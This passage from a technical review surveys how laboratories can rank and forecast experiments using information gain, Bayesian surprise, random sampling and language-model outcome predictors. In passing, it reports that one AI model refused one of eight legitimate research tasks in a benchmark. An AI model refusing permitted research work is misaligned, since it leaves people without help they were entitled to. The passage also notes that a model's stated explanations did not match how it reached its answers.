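1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the prior.
2. Simulate a result that the experiment could give if that hypothesis were true.
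3. Divide the probability of that result under the hypothesis by its average probability under many other hypotheses drawn from the prior.
4. Take the logarithm, and average it over many repetitions.

Step 3 puts one simulation inside another, which makes the method slow. Reducing its mean squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much computing, compared with 10 times for an ordinary simulation. Newer methods save time by fitting a single approximation to the average probability and reusing it for every simulated result.

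All these methods need a prior and a simulator, and a laboratory with a strange proposal often has neither. Some researchers now get both from language models. In BED-LLM, by Choudhury and colleagues, a language model lists possible answers. The program discards any that contradict earlier replies, because the model often suggested such answers, and treats the rest as equally likely, because the model put nearly all its confidence in a few. The program then asks the question with the highest expected gain. On average, this raised the success rate in 20 Questions by 37.4 percentage points compared with asking the model for its next question.

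Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tried the approach on biology. Each task had a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells, and 16 related experiments with hidden results. The system had to choose which result to reveal next. Igoe and colleagues trained one model to estimate the probability of the hypothesis and another to simulate results. For each candidate experiment, the models generated one favourable and one unfavourable result, calculated how far each would shift the estimated probability of the hypothesis, and weighted each shift by the probability of that result.

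The first experiment chosen this way gained 0.155 bits of information on average, compared with 0.062 for the best model that simply picked an experiment when asked and 0.023 for random choice. The trained model did no better than the others when asked to pick directly, so the improvement came from the explicit calculation. However, a version of the same trained model measured the information gained, which may have biased the results towards its own choices. A fairer measure is how many experiments each method needed to become confident of the truth. Choosing by calculation took 30–40% fewer experiments than choosing at random, but did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5, a commercial model that picked without the calculation.

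Igoe and colleagues also found that every model updated too strongly on evidence. The worst, an untrained model answering without reasoning, changed its log-odds about eight times as much as the results justified. At that rate, a result that should double the odds would multiply them by about 200. A model that predicts such large updates will overestimate how much most experiments would teach, so a laboratory should check a model's past updates before relying on its estimates.

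*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that choosing the best experiment one at a time can also be short-sighted. Measuring an assay's error rate, for example, has no immediate gain because it doesn't show whether a drug works, but it may make every later result much easier to interpret. Rainforth and colleagues describe methods that plan the whole sequence in advance, although these need a simulator good enough to model the later experiments too.

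### A confident expert sees little to learn

A perfectly decisive test removes all the uncertainty about an idea, so its expected gain equals the entropy beforehand.

| Probability that the idea works | Expected gain from a decisive test |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits |
| 2% | 0.14 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |

If an expert gives an idea a 1% chance of being right, the expected information gain from testing it is about a twelfth of that from testing an idea with even odds. A laboratory that ranks experiments this way, using the expert's probabilities, will therefore put the ideas the expert disbelieves near the bottom. If the expert's confidence is mistaken, the method cannot correct it, because it starts from the expert's probabilities.

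The low value is right if the expert is right, since 99 of every 100 such tests would only confirm what the expert already thought. But suppose 5% of the ideas the expert rates at 1% actually work. A result the expert gave probability *q* carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*) bits of surprise, so each success gives the expert 6.6 bits and each failure 0.014. The average is 0.35 bits per test, more than four times the expert's estimate of 0.08. Overconfident experts therefore undervalue the tests that would teach them the most.

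A laboratory can reduce the problem by mixing the AI's and the expert's forecasts. Suppose the AI gives a proposal a 60% chance, the expert gives it 1%, and the laboratory weights the AI at 0.3 and the expert at 0.7. The mixed probability is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 1% = 18.7%, which makes a decisive test worth about 0.70 bits. Even a weight of 0.05 on the AI would raise the test's value to 0.24 bits, from 0.08 under the expert's forecast alone.

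#### Choosing the weights

Because the weights now largely determine which experiments look informative, they should be justified by past forecasts. Bayes' rule can update the weight on each forecaster, just as it updates the probability of an idea. If the proposal works, the weight on the AI rises from 30% to 96%, since the AI gave success 60 times the expert's probability. If it fails, the weight falls to 15%, and after three such failures it is below 3%. An AI system that rates everything at 60% would soon lose its influence, though only after the laboratory had paid for several tests. The update also treats each result as separate evidence, which would be wrong if the proposals all failed because of the same faulty assay.

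The mixed figure of 18.7% is suitable for deciding which experiments would be informative, but not for estimating their benefits. In most of the published records, AI proposals succeeded less than 10% of the time, so 18.7% is probably too high for a proposal that an expert has rejected. A laboratory with a record of similar proposals can use its own base rate as a third forecast. If that rate is 2%, a decisive test would yield an expected 0.14 bits, somewhat more than under the expert's forecast and much less than under the mixed one.

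Another approach avoids weights by considering a range of priors. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) cites work on such ranges, known as ambiguity sets. If the laboratory ranked experiments by their smallest gain under any prior in the range, it would value this test at 0.08 bits, because the range includes the expert's 1%. This ranking would protect the laboratory from experiments that look informative only because of an inflated forecast, but it would also let the expert veto experiments again.

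### Testing where the forecasts differ

A laboratory may want to learn which forecaster to trust as well as whether one idea works. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a system that chooses experiments to distinguish between rival scientific models while also estimating each model's unknown quantities. It relies on a rule that splits the expected gain into two parts:

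total gain = gain about which model is right + gain about the details within each model.

The same split works if we treat the expert and the AI as rival models. In an invented example, the AI proposes that an old drug kills a resistant bacterium, and the laboratory can test the drug at one of three doses. The expert expects the drug to fail at the low and medium doses, but gives it an even chance of working at a very high dose, where many compounds kill bacteria. We again give the expert a weight of 0.7 and the AI a weight of 0.3.

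| Dose | Expert's forecast | AI's forecast | Total gain | Gain about whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% | 0.15 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Medium | 1% | 60% | 0.70 bits | 0.35 bits |
| High | 50% | 60% | 1.00 bit | 0.01 bits |

The high dose has the largest total gain because its result is the hardest to predict. But it would reveal almost nothing about the disagreement, since both forecasters expect nearly the same result. The medium dose best separates the two forecasters, and its result would also affect how much weight to give the AI's next proposal. To find such a test, a laboratory has to ask the expert and the AI to forecast the results of several versions of an experiment, not just to judge the idea.

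### When every prior is wrong

Mixing forecasts helps only if at least one of them allows for the truth. Rainforth and colleagues warn that Bayesian design can go badly wrong when no hypothesis in the model matches reality. Before Krenn understood MELVIN's two-crystal design, he would have assigned probability only to states with up to nine dimensions, so an experiment that could detect a tenth would have had no expected gain for him. Worse, Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so he would have had to explain any sign of a tenth dimension as noise.

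The simplest protection is to reserve some probability for "none of these". Even with only 2% reserved, a decisive test for an unlisted explanation would yield an expected 0.14 bits of information. This doesn't identify the missing explanation, but it keeps the possibility of one in the calculation, and the reserved probability will rise after a run of results that every listed hypothesis predicted badly.

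A laboratory can also check its probabilities by comparing the surprise it expected with the surprise it got. If the probabilities are right, the two should match on average. With the mixed forecast of 18.7%, the laboratory should expect 0.70 bits per decisive test, but if only 2% of such ideas work, the results will average about 0.34 bits. The forecasts were too uncertain if the results are less surprising than expected, and too confident if they are more surprising. Overconfidence can take a long time to detect. If 5% of the ideas that an expert rates at 1% actually work, the laboratory would need to test about 60 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

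### AutoDiscovery and Bayesian surprise

Expected information gain requires a forecast of every possible result. Some systems instead measure how far a result changed their beliefs once they have it, and use that to decide where to look next. Bayesian surprise is the distance between the beliefs before and after a result:

surprise = sum over all hypotheses of *p*<sub>after</sub> × log(*p*<sub>after</sub> / *p*<sub>before</sub>).

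This distance is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and its average over the possible results is the expected information gain. For the instrument with a 5% chance of working, a pass in the simulator would give 0.46 bits of surprise and a fail would give 0.03. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to the same 0.089 bits as before.

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches datasets for surprising findings without a human giving it a research question. Language models propose a hypothesis, write and run code to test it, and interpret the output. The system then measures how much the result changed the model's belief about the hypothesis.

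To measure the belief beforehand, the system asks the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the *k*<sub>1</sub> "true" answers. It asks *n* more times with the experimental results in the prompt and counts *k*<sub>2</sub>. It turns the counts into Beta distributions, which describe beliefs about an unknown probability. Beta(1, 1) treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, each "true" answer adds 1 to the first number, and each "false" answer adds 1 to the second:

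before: Beta(1 + *k*<sub>1</sub>, 1 + *n* − *k*<sub>1</sub>)

after: Beta(1 + *k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub>, 1 + (*n* − *k*<sub>1</sub>) + (*n* − *k*<sub>2</sub>))

The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. A result counts as a surprise only if the average belief also crosses 50%, or moves to or from exactly 50%, so becoming more confident in an existing opinion does not count.

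Suppose the model answers "true" 1 time out of 10 before the experiment and all 10 times afterwards. The first distribution is Beta(2, 10), with an average of 2/12, or 17%. The second is Beta(12, 10), with an average of 12/22, or 55%. The divergence is about 5.9 bits, and the finding counts because the belief has crossed 50%. If the model had answered "true" only 8 times out of 10 afterwards, the ten earlier answers would have kept the average down to 10/22, or 45%, and the finding would not have counted.

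The size of the divergence also depends on how many times the system queries the model. With the same data and the same proportions of answers, collecting 20 answers per round instead of 10 would roughly double the divergence, to 12.5 bits. Repeated answers from one model are not independent evidence, so the divergence does not measure the strength of the finding. AutoDiscovery's search mostly avoids this problem because it scores every result as either 1 (a surprise) or 0.

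#### The search

The system arranges its hypotheses as a tree, with new hypotheses branching off the findings that prompted them. It uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search to decide which branch to extend, giving each branch the score

surprises in the branch / *N* + *C* × √(2 ln *N*<sub>parent</sub> / *N*),

where *N* is the number of visits to the branch, *N*<sub>parent</sub> is the number of visits to the branch above it, and *C* sets how strongly the search favours neglected areas. The first part favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches that the search has rarely visited. After each experiment, the system updates the counts along the path back to the root. A further rule limits how many hypotheses can grow from one finding until the search has visited it more often, so that the system doesn't exhaust its budget in one place.

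Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It produced 5–29% more findings that surprised the model than other search methods, and it produced the most on 17 of the 21 datasets. They then asked people with postgraduate training in science and technology to judge findings from four datasets, with three judges for each finding. The findings surprised the judges 67% of the time. When the search instead rewarded ideas that the model called useful, interesting or surprising, its findings surprised the judges 21%, 15% and 11% of the time, respectively.

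The comparison with the last figure matters most because it shows that asking a model whether an idea is surprising works much worse than measuring whether its answers change. But a third of the findings surprised only the model. People may already have known some of these, so a laboratory that used the system on its own could spend part of its budget on experiments that only fill gaps in the model's knowledge.

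#### Surprises that earlier findings implied

AutoDiscovery measured the model's prior belief without showing it what the search had already found, so it can count one discovery several times. For example, if a drug unexpectedly works in men and then in women, we should expect it to work in adults as a whole, but a model that hasn't been shown the first two results may still rate that as unlikely.

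In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), experts in neuroscience and social science each received 50 hypotheses, along with the most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. The earlier findings substantially implied 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising (about 30%), and 8 of the 32 in social science (25%). The samples are small, but they suggest that a raw count of surprises overstates how much new knowledge the search has produced.

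When the researchers showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior, the number of surprises fell by about 37%. About 54% of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original total appeared. An earlier finding can create a new surprise by moving the prior in the wrong direction, so updating the prior does more than remove duplicates.

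Using the updated beliefs as the search's reward did not by itself increase the number of surprises that remained after updating. That number rose, by about 31%, only when the system also discarded duplicates, skipped hypotheses that earlier findings had largely settled, and favoured those least like what it had already tested. Agarwal and colleagues caution that this filtering may also discard hypotheses worth revisiting when the evidence conflicts. An unexpected first result is one of the best reasons to run a similar experiment again, so a laboratory should budget for replications separately.

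### Surprise, error and usefulness

A mistake in an experiment can also produce a surprising result. Two annotators checked 175 of AutoDiscovery's experiments on one dataset and found that the code carried out the planned experiment correctly in 98% of them. But even rare errors matter when an idea is unlikely to work. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. If an idea had a 1% chance of working, most positive results would be false, and the expected information gain would fall from 0.08 to 0.05 bits, a loss of more than a third. If the idea had a 50% chance, the same error rate would reduce the gain by only 14%.

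Expected information gain accounts for such errors if the simulator includes them, which is why the question about thrash metal scored so low. Bayesian surprise accounts for them only if the observer allows for the result being wrong. A model that answers "true" 10 times out of 10 after reading a program's output has given little weight to the chance of a bug. Rewarding surprise therefore steers a search towards errors as well as discoveries, and somebody should check a surprising result before the search builds on it.

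A finding that provides a lot of information is not necessarily useful. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges rated the findings of AutoDiscovery, which searches for Bayesian surprise, at 0.73 for interest and 0.79 for usefulness. Findings from searches that used three other rewards scored between 0.73 and 0.76 for interest and between 0.78 and 0.80 for usefulness. Searching for Bayesian surprise made the findings far more surprising to people, but not noticeably more useful. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. It may also be that findings from one dataset are about equally useful however a system chooses them.

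The formula has no term for importance. A decisive test of a trivial idea that has even odds of being true gains 1 bit, while proposal B, with a 3% chance of returning 100 times its cost, gains 0.19 bits. A laboratory that ranked proposals by information alone would test the trivial idea first. Information is worth paying for when it could change a decision that matters. It therefore makes sense to use payoffs to choose which questions to pursue, and expected information gain per unit of cost to choose among tests of the same question.

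### Choosing experiments at random

All these methods use current beliefs to choose experiments, and some simulations suggest that this can be worse than choosing at random. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of scientists exploring an artificial world in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*. The world was a statistical pattern with 20 or 100 measurable properties and 2 to 30 clusters. In each experiment, a simulated scientist fixed one property and observed others. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network trained to compress and reconstruct the observations. The scientists shared data or theories with each other.

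Dubova and colleagues compared seven ways for groups of simulated scientists to choose their next experiment. Three were to look near observations that their theory explained well (confirmation), near observations it explained badly (falsification), or where two scientists' theories disagreed. Two more combined disagreement with either confirmation or falsification. The last two were to look for observations as different as possible from earlier ones, and to choose at random. The main experiment consisted of 9,060 simulations that varied the kind of world, the group size and the method of communication.

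Random choice produced the most accurate theories of the whole world, and confirmation the least accurate. But the order almost reversed when each group judged its theories only on the data it had collected. The confirming groups had gathered a narrow set of observations that were easy to explain, so their theories looked excellent to them. Giving the scientists up to 100 random observations each before they started did not change the ranking.

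#### Objections to the model

The final test favoured random choice because Dubova and colleagues scored theories on representative samples of the whole world, which random experiments provide. That test is fair if the goal is an accurate general theory, but a laboratory looking for one effective drug among thousands of compounds does not need to predict precisely how the ineffective ones behave. A commenter on a blog post by Jessica (2022), *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, similarly argued that scientists want useful accuracy, even at the expense of some useless accuracy.

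The theory-driven strategies were also crude. They chose points close to earlier observations, which made a narrow sample likely, and none calculated expected information gain. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that more careful methods can beat random choice when the scientist starts with accurate knowledge of the problem, but can mislead when that knowledge is wrong, which is the usual worry with proposals outside expert priors.

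Jessica points out that nobody can sample at random from a set of possible experiments without first deciding what belongs in the set, and that this decision already involves a theory. In the simulation, the researchers defined the set. A laboratory can easily draw lots from a list of AI proposals, but the sample will represent only the experiments the AI proposed. The simulation also treats all experiments as equally expensive and does not reward scientists for specialising.

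Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, repeated the comparison in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023), using four established models of human thinking as the truth to be recovered. They compared random choice with four other strategies on each model. Random choice was significantly better in 8 of the 16 comparisons and significantly worse in 1, with no clear difference in the other 7. The one strategy that beat it was falsification, which reduced the error by about 2% on a model of how people choose between gambles.

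Musslick and colleagues attribute the success of random choice to its wider range of observations, but this explanation is incomplete, because the falsification strategy that won also collected a much narrower range of results than random choice did. Both studies used simulated data, so they show that random choice can be surprisingly effective, but not how often it would do best in a real laboratory.

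#### A fair test for favoured theories

In the comments on Jessica's post, a reader named Sandro recalled an example of this problem from economics. Researchers disagreed about Nash equilibrium, a prediction of how people will play a game if each responds as well as possible to the others. Believers and sceptics each chose games that suited their view, so believers' experiments showed it predicting behaviour well and sceptics' experiments showed it predicting badly. This prompted the proposal to test the theory on randomly selected games.

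Dubova does not recommend replacing designed experiments with random ones, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026). Adding a few random experiments may not be enough to improve a theory either. In the simulation, the theory-driven scientists chose 10% of their experiments at random and still did worse than those who chose all of theirs at random. They misjudged their own success because they evaluated their theories on all the data they had collected, most of which came from experiments they had selected. A laboratory that runs some randomly drawn proposals can avoid that mistake by recording its forecasts for them in advance and scoring those forecasts separately from the rest.

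## Using AI models to forecast the results of proposed experiments

A laboratory needs a forecast of an experiment's result to estimate what it might gain or learn from running it. Experts can supply forecasts, but not for thousands of proposals. Outcome predictors are models that forecast experimental results, and most recent ones are language models. They read a description of the proposal, sometimes with related papers or records of past experiments, and either pick the better of two proposals or estimate how much a proposal would improve some measurement. The most detailed tests of these predictors come from AI research, where experiments run on computers and produce a score.

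### How to score a predictor

Suppose a laboratory runs four proposals and measures gains of 5 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and −3 for D. The predictor had forecast 3, 2, 4 and 0. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gave the better proposal the higher forecast. It got four of the six pairs right (67%) but wrongly ranked C above both A and B. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0.4 here, compares the forecast and measured orderings as a whole. It is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

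Regret is the gain the laboratory loses by missing the best proposal. If it can run only one experiment and follows the forecasts, it runs C and gains 1 instead of 5, a regret of 4. If it can run two, it runs C and A, and the regret is 0. Of these measures, regret suits triage best, because a laboratory cares little about the order of proposals it will never run.

A predictor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so about 20% of the proposals it rates at 20% work. A predictor can rank proposals perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gives 60%, 50% and 40% to proposals whose real chances are 3%, 2% and 0.5%, the order is right. But at a break-even probability of 1%, all three look worth testing when the third is not.

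### A trained model against panels of experts

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model can tell which of two AI research ideas will perform better. They extracted ideas and results from conference papers and paired ideas only within a paper, so the same team had compared both under the same conditions. The winner was the idea that did better on most of at least three benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and students checked the test pairs against the original papers. Every test pair included an idea published after June 2024, when the training data of the base model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended.

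The system works in four steps:

1. A language model searches for related papers published before June 2024.
2. It summarises each paper with the current question in mind.
3. It discards the summaries that aren't relevant.
4. A version of GPT-4.1, trained on the 6,000 pairs, reads the research goal, both ideas and the summaries, and names a winner.

The trained system was right on 77% of the test pairs, while GPT-4.1 without this training was right on 51.9% with the same papers. Other models of the time without this training did no better than chance. Training on the outcomes alone worked, but when the model was trained to write out its reasoning first, its accuracy was only 48%. The system therefore predicts results without giving reasons, so an expert who disagrees with it has no stated assumptions to check.

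Wen and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right winner in both orders of the two ideas. A model that guesses at random each time averages 25%, and one that guesses once and keeps that answer when the order is switched averages 50%. A score near 50% could therefore come from a model that can predict some results but often changes its answer with the order. The experts in the comparison answered each question only once, so the rule was stricter for the model.

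For that comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 difficult pairs, with five judging each pair. The table gives 95% intervals calculated from the counts.

| Forecaster | Pairs | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained system, all published pairs | 1,585 | about 1,220 | 77% | 75–79% |
| Trained system, difficult pairs | 45 | 29 | 64.4% | 50–77% |
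| Majority of five experts, difficult pairs | 45 | 22 | 48.9% | 35–63% |
| Best expert on each topic, difficult pairs | 45 | 27 | 60.0% | 45–73% |
| Trained system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 21 | 63.6% | 47–78% |

The experts did no better than chance. The system got seven more pairs right, which could be luck. The best experts' 60% is less impressive than it looks, because Wen and colleagues picked each topic's best expert after seeing the answers. If five people guessed nine pairs by tossing coins, the best scorer would get about 69% right on average. The experts also agreed with each other very little. On average they sided with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, and five people tossing coins would do so about 69% of the time.

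Each expert spent about nine minutes on each pair. That is a fair test of how well experts judge proposals when they read through a long list quickly, but it doesn't show how well they would do after a week of study.

The last row of the table comes closest to real triage. The unpublished ideas came from the experiment in which Si and colleagues had researchers carry out human and AI proposals. The system predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline, the existing method. It was right on 21 of 33, but the interval includes 50%. The result should also be compared with always choosing the baseline, since most new ideas fail. If the baseline won 21 of these 33 contests, that rule would score just as well.

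### Smaller models, trained the same way

A small model can predict results well if it is trained to. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) built 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a shared test. It trained Qwen3-8B, an open model far smaller than GPT-4.1, to predict which method in a pair scored higher. Under the same order-swapping rule, the model's accuracy rose from 20–25% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. The small model was more accurate when the two scores were far apart (about 85%) than when they were close (71%).

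This test was easier than forecasting in one respect. Mule and colleagues split the ideas from each period into training and test sets, so the model had trained on ideas as recent as the ones in the test and did not have to predict the results of later research. On later pairs that Wen's group supplied, the same model scored 63.4%, and a version trained to reason before answering scored 67.5%.

The versions that reason also explain their answers, which would help a puzzled expert if the explanations were reliable. Some were coherent, but one version, with an overall accuracy of 71%, began justifying its choices by saying that an idea was more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates. Reviewers should treat such explanations as suggestions about what to check, not as reports of how the model reached its answer.

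### Forecasts from records of past experiments

A laboratory usually knows more about its own equipment and methods than any published paper reports. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much that knowledge helps in forecasting results. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, including training language models from scratch, teaching them mathematics and making them run faster. The experiments had taken 171,862 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. In each setting, every experiment changed the same starting recipe. A language model, by default Claude Opus 5, read the recipe and the proposed change, and forecast the gain.

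Wang and colleagues compared forecasts in five settings, made with and without the records of earlier experiments from the same setting. The records raised the average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. If forecasts and results both follow bell curves, this means picking the better of two experiments about 79% of the time instead of 68%. The correlation of 0.51 without records also shows that newer models can forecast AI experiments well above chance without special training, which the models in the 2025 test could not do.

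Records mattered more than the choice of model. When Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models in one setting, rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records beat the best one without. Having Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

#### Choosing three experiments out of sixteen

To test whether better forecasts lead to better choices, Wang and colleagues divided the experiments into random groups of 16 and had each method choose three from each group. They measured regret, the gap between the best of the three and the best of the 16. Records cut regret by an average of 58% across the five settings.

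The most complete comparison used a small model called OLMo3-100M. Choosing an experiment at random gave a regret of 0.0132 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Opus 5 reduced this to 0.0028 without records and 0.0007 with them. But results on the unmodified recipe vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.0054, so the "best" of the 16 had often won partly by luck. Avoiding most of the 0.0132 is still a real improvement, but the further 0.0021 from adding records is smaller than the noise in a single run.

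Ranking the whole list well doesn't guarantee a good choice from the top. In the setting about making a model run faster, Opus 5 with records had a rank correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for a much simpler method. But the simpler method had lower regret, at 1.62 tokens per second against 2.53. A laboratory should compare predictors by the measure that matches its decision.

Forecasts are much cheaper than experiments. Scoring 16 candidates cost about $6.30, while a typical experiment cost about $127 in computing. Running three chosen experiments would therefore cost about $390 including the forecasts, compared with about $2,030 for all 16. Records of past experiments are expensive for a laboratory that has none. At the same price per hour, the 320 past experiments behind the OLMo3-100M forecasts would cost about $17,000.

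#### When similar experiments mislead

A laboratory with no records of its own can use records from other settings. When Wang and colleagues gave the model 244 records from four other settings and asked it to forecast results in a fifth, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. A nearest-neighbour method, which finds the past experiments most similar to a proposal and predicts the median of their gains, reached only 0.36 with the same records.

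A proposal to train Nanochat, a small language model, with a variant of Muon shows why. Muon is a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training, and Nanochat's standard recipe already uses it. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other settings, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. The change actually made Nanochat worse by 0.036. Opus 5, reading only the recipe and the proposal, had predicted that it would make Nanochat worse by 0.035. Across all the Nanochat proposals, choosing by nearest neighbours led to almost twice the regret of choosing at random (0.0153 against 0.0083).

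This is a small example of the reference class problem. The past experiments were worded like the proposal but started from different recipes. People make the same mistake when they say that "something like this" worked elsewhere. Before applying another group's success rate to its own experiment, a laboratory should check what its setup already includes.

#### From a ranking to a probability

The predictors built by Wen's and Mule's groups predict a winner, and the one that Wang and colleagues tested gives a median gain, but none of them gives a probability of success. To compare a proposal with its break-even probability, a laboratory must convert the forecast into a probability. The simplest way is to check how often past proposals with similar forecasts worked. If 6 of the last 40 proposals with forecasts in the top quarter worked, the next one in that quarter has about a 15% chance of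 working.

Skipping this step and asking the model for a probability would be risky. According to Wang and colleagues, SciPredict, a benchmark of experiments in the natural sciences, found problems with accuracy and calibration, and in a study where models forecast the results of social science experiments, they ranked the effects fairly well but systematically overestimated their size.

### Choosing one experiment after another

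Researchers usually choose each experiment based on the previous result, rather than from a fixed list. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models do this compared with experts. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and TasteVal covers the last two.

It consists of eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model then decides what to do next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with the same coding agent and no AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted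 each task, and the model is compared with the best attempt.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because multipliers varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier was still 2.25 when everyone was compared on the other seven. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost about $280 on average, and an expert's cost about $9,100, most of it salary.

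The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent change. The two trends can differ because progress on a task usually slows down. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours on tiny improvements, a model that reaches the same score in 20 hours gets a multiplier of 2, even if it then improves very little. The slower trend is more relevant to a laboratory that wants a better result and not only a faster one.

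#### What the multiplier leaves out

Researchers use "taste" for different things. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the intuition and judgement that guide a researcher's decisions, and concentrates on which experiments to select. TASTE, by Baig and colleagues, scores agreement with experts, whereas TasteVal scores actual results. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge a gap in TasteVal, whose tasks come with the problem already chosen. A model could be excellent at improving a given score but poor at recognising which questions deserve an experiment. TasteVal's multiplier also counts only the computing time spent on experiments. A model can think for any length of time between them, and in a smaller comparison Opus 5's multiplier rose with the amount of thinking.

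Every task also has a fast and reliable score. In variants of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and told the model only that somebody would score its work. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts Opus 5 was compared with had seen the scores. But we would expect a drop, and many research problems have no fast and reliable score.

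The models were worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. A laboratory can make up for this by requiring repeats in the protocol.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting directly by having models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main study, given the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores. They measured each error relative to the typical change from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change every time gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation between runs makes an average error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models averaged about 0.4, roughly halfway between the two. These models can therefore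 choose experiments more efficiently than experts while still being wrong about many individual results.

### Whether this carries over to proposals that puzzle experts

These studies show that predictors can beat experts on average, but a laboratory with a strange proposal needs to know how often the predictor is right when it disagrees with an expert.

In Wen's comparison, the experts were wrong about 23 of the 45 pairs, and the system was right about seven more pairs than they were. The system must therefore have been right about at least seven of those 23, and could have been right about all of them. This means that when only one side was right, it was the system in 59% to 100% of cases. That is encouraging, but it comes from a few dozen pairs of published ideas, and the experts were choosing between two plausible methods rather than rejecting one as absurd.

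#### Ideas that people chose to run

A predictor trained on papers learns only from ideas that researchers thought worth testing and publishing, so it has little basis for predicting the results of ideas they dismissed. It might also learn the field's habits instead of what works.

Wen and colleagues tested the system for such biases. It was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. They then had a language model propose hundreds of other possible biases and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was 81% accurate when a suspected bias pointed to the right answer and 69% accurate when it pointed to the wrong one. It leaned towards complicated and specialised ideas, but showed no strong preference for incremental ideas over entirely new ones. This suggests the system doesn't simply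 penalise novelty, at least among ideas conventional enough to be published.

Moving to another field reduced accuracy more. Mule and colleagues tested their small model, trained only on language tasks, on 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 45.7%. GPT-5, which had not had the special training, also fell, from 61.1% to 46.0%, so part of the drop came from harder pairs. But the small model fell about twice as far and lost its lead over GPT-5.

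The tests also include almost no truly new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions that AI models made in their study. None contained an important component that was new to the literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either. We therefore know little about how well people or AI models forecast the results of testing such ideas.

A laboratory can check for this problem by scoring the predictor separately on proposals that experts rejected or could not judge. Its archive may already contain some that were run anyway, and the random arm will supply more. About 85 independent pairs of proposals are needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing a predictor that is right 65% of the time from random guessing. Comparing measured gains works better than counting successes, because in most pairs of unusual proposals both will fail.

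#### Errors that the proposer and the predictor share

When one AI model approves an experiment that another proposed, the approval may not be an independent second opinion, because models trained on the same papers can be wrong in the same way. If the same model both proposes and approves the experiment, its approval may add no information.

Suppose a model considers 1,000 ideas, of which 20 would work. It classifies 90% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones as promising, and proposes only those. That gives 18 good proposals and 196 bad ones, so 8.4% would work. A predictor that makes exactly the same classifications approves all 214, and the share stays at 8.4%. A predictor that is equally accurate but whose mistakes are independent of the first model's approves about 16 of the good proposals and 39 of the bad ones, which raises the share to 29%. Most real predictors will fall between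 these cases.

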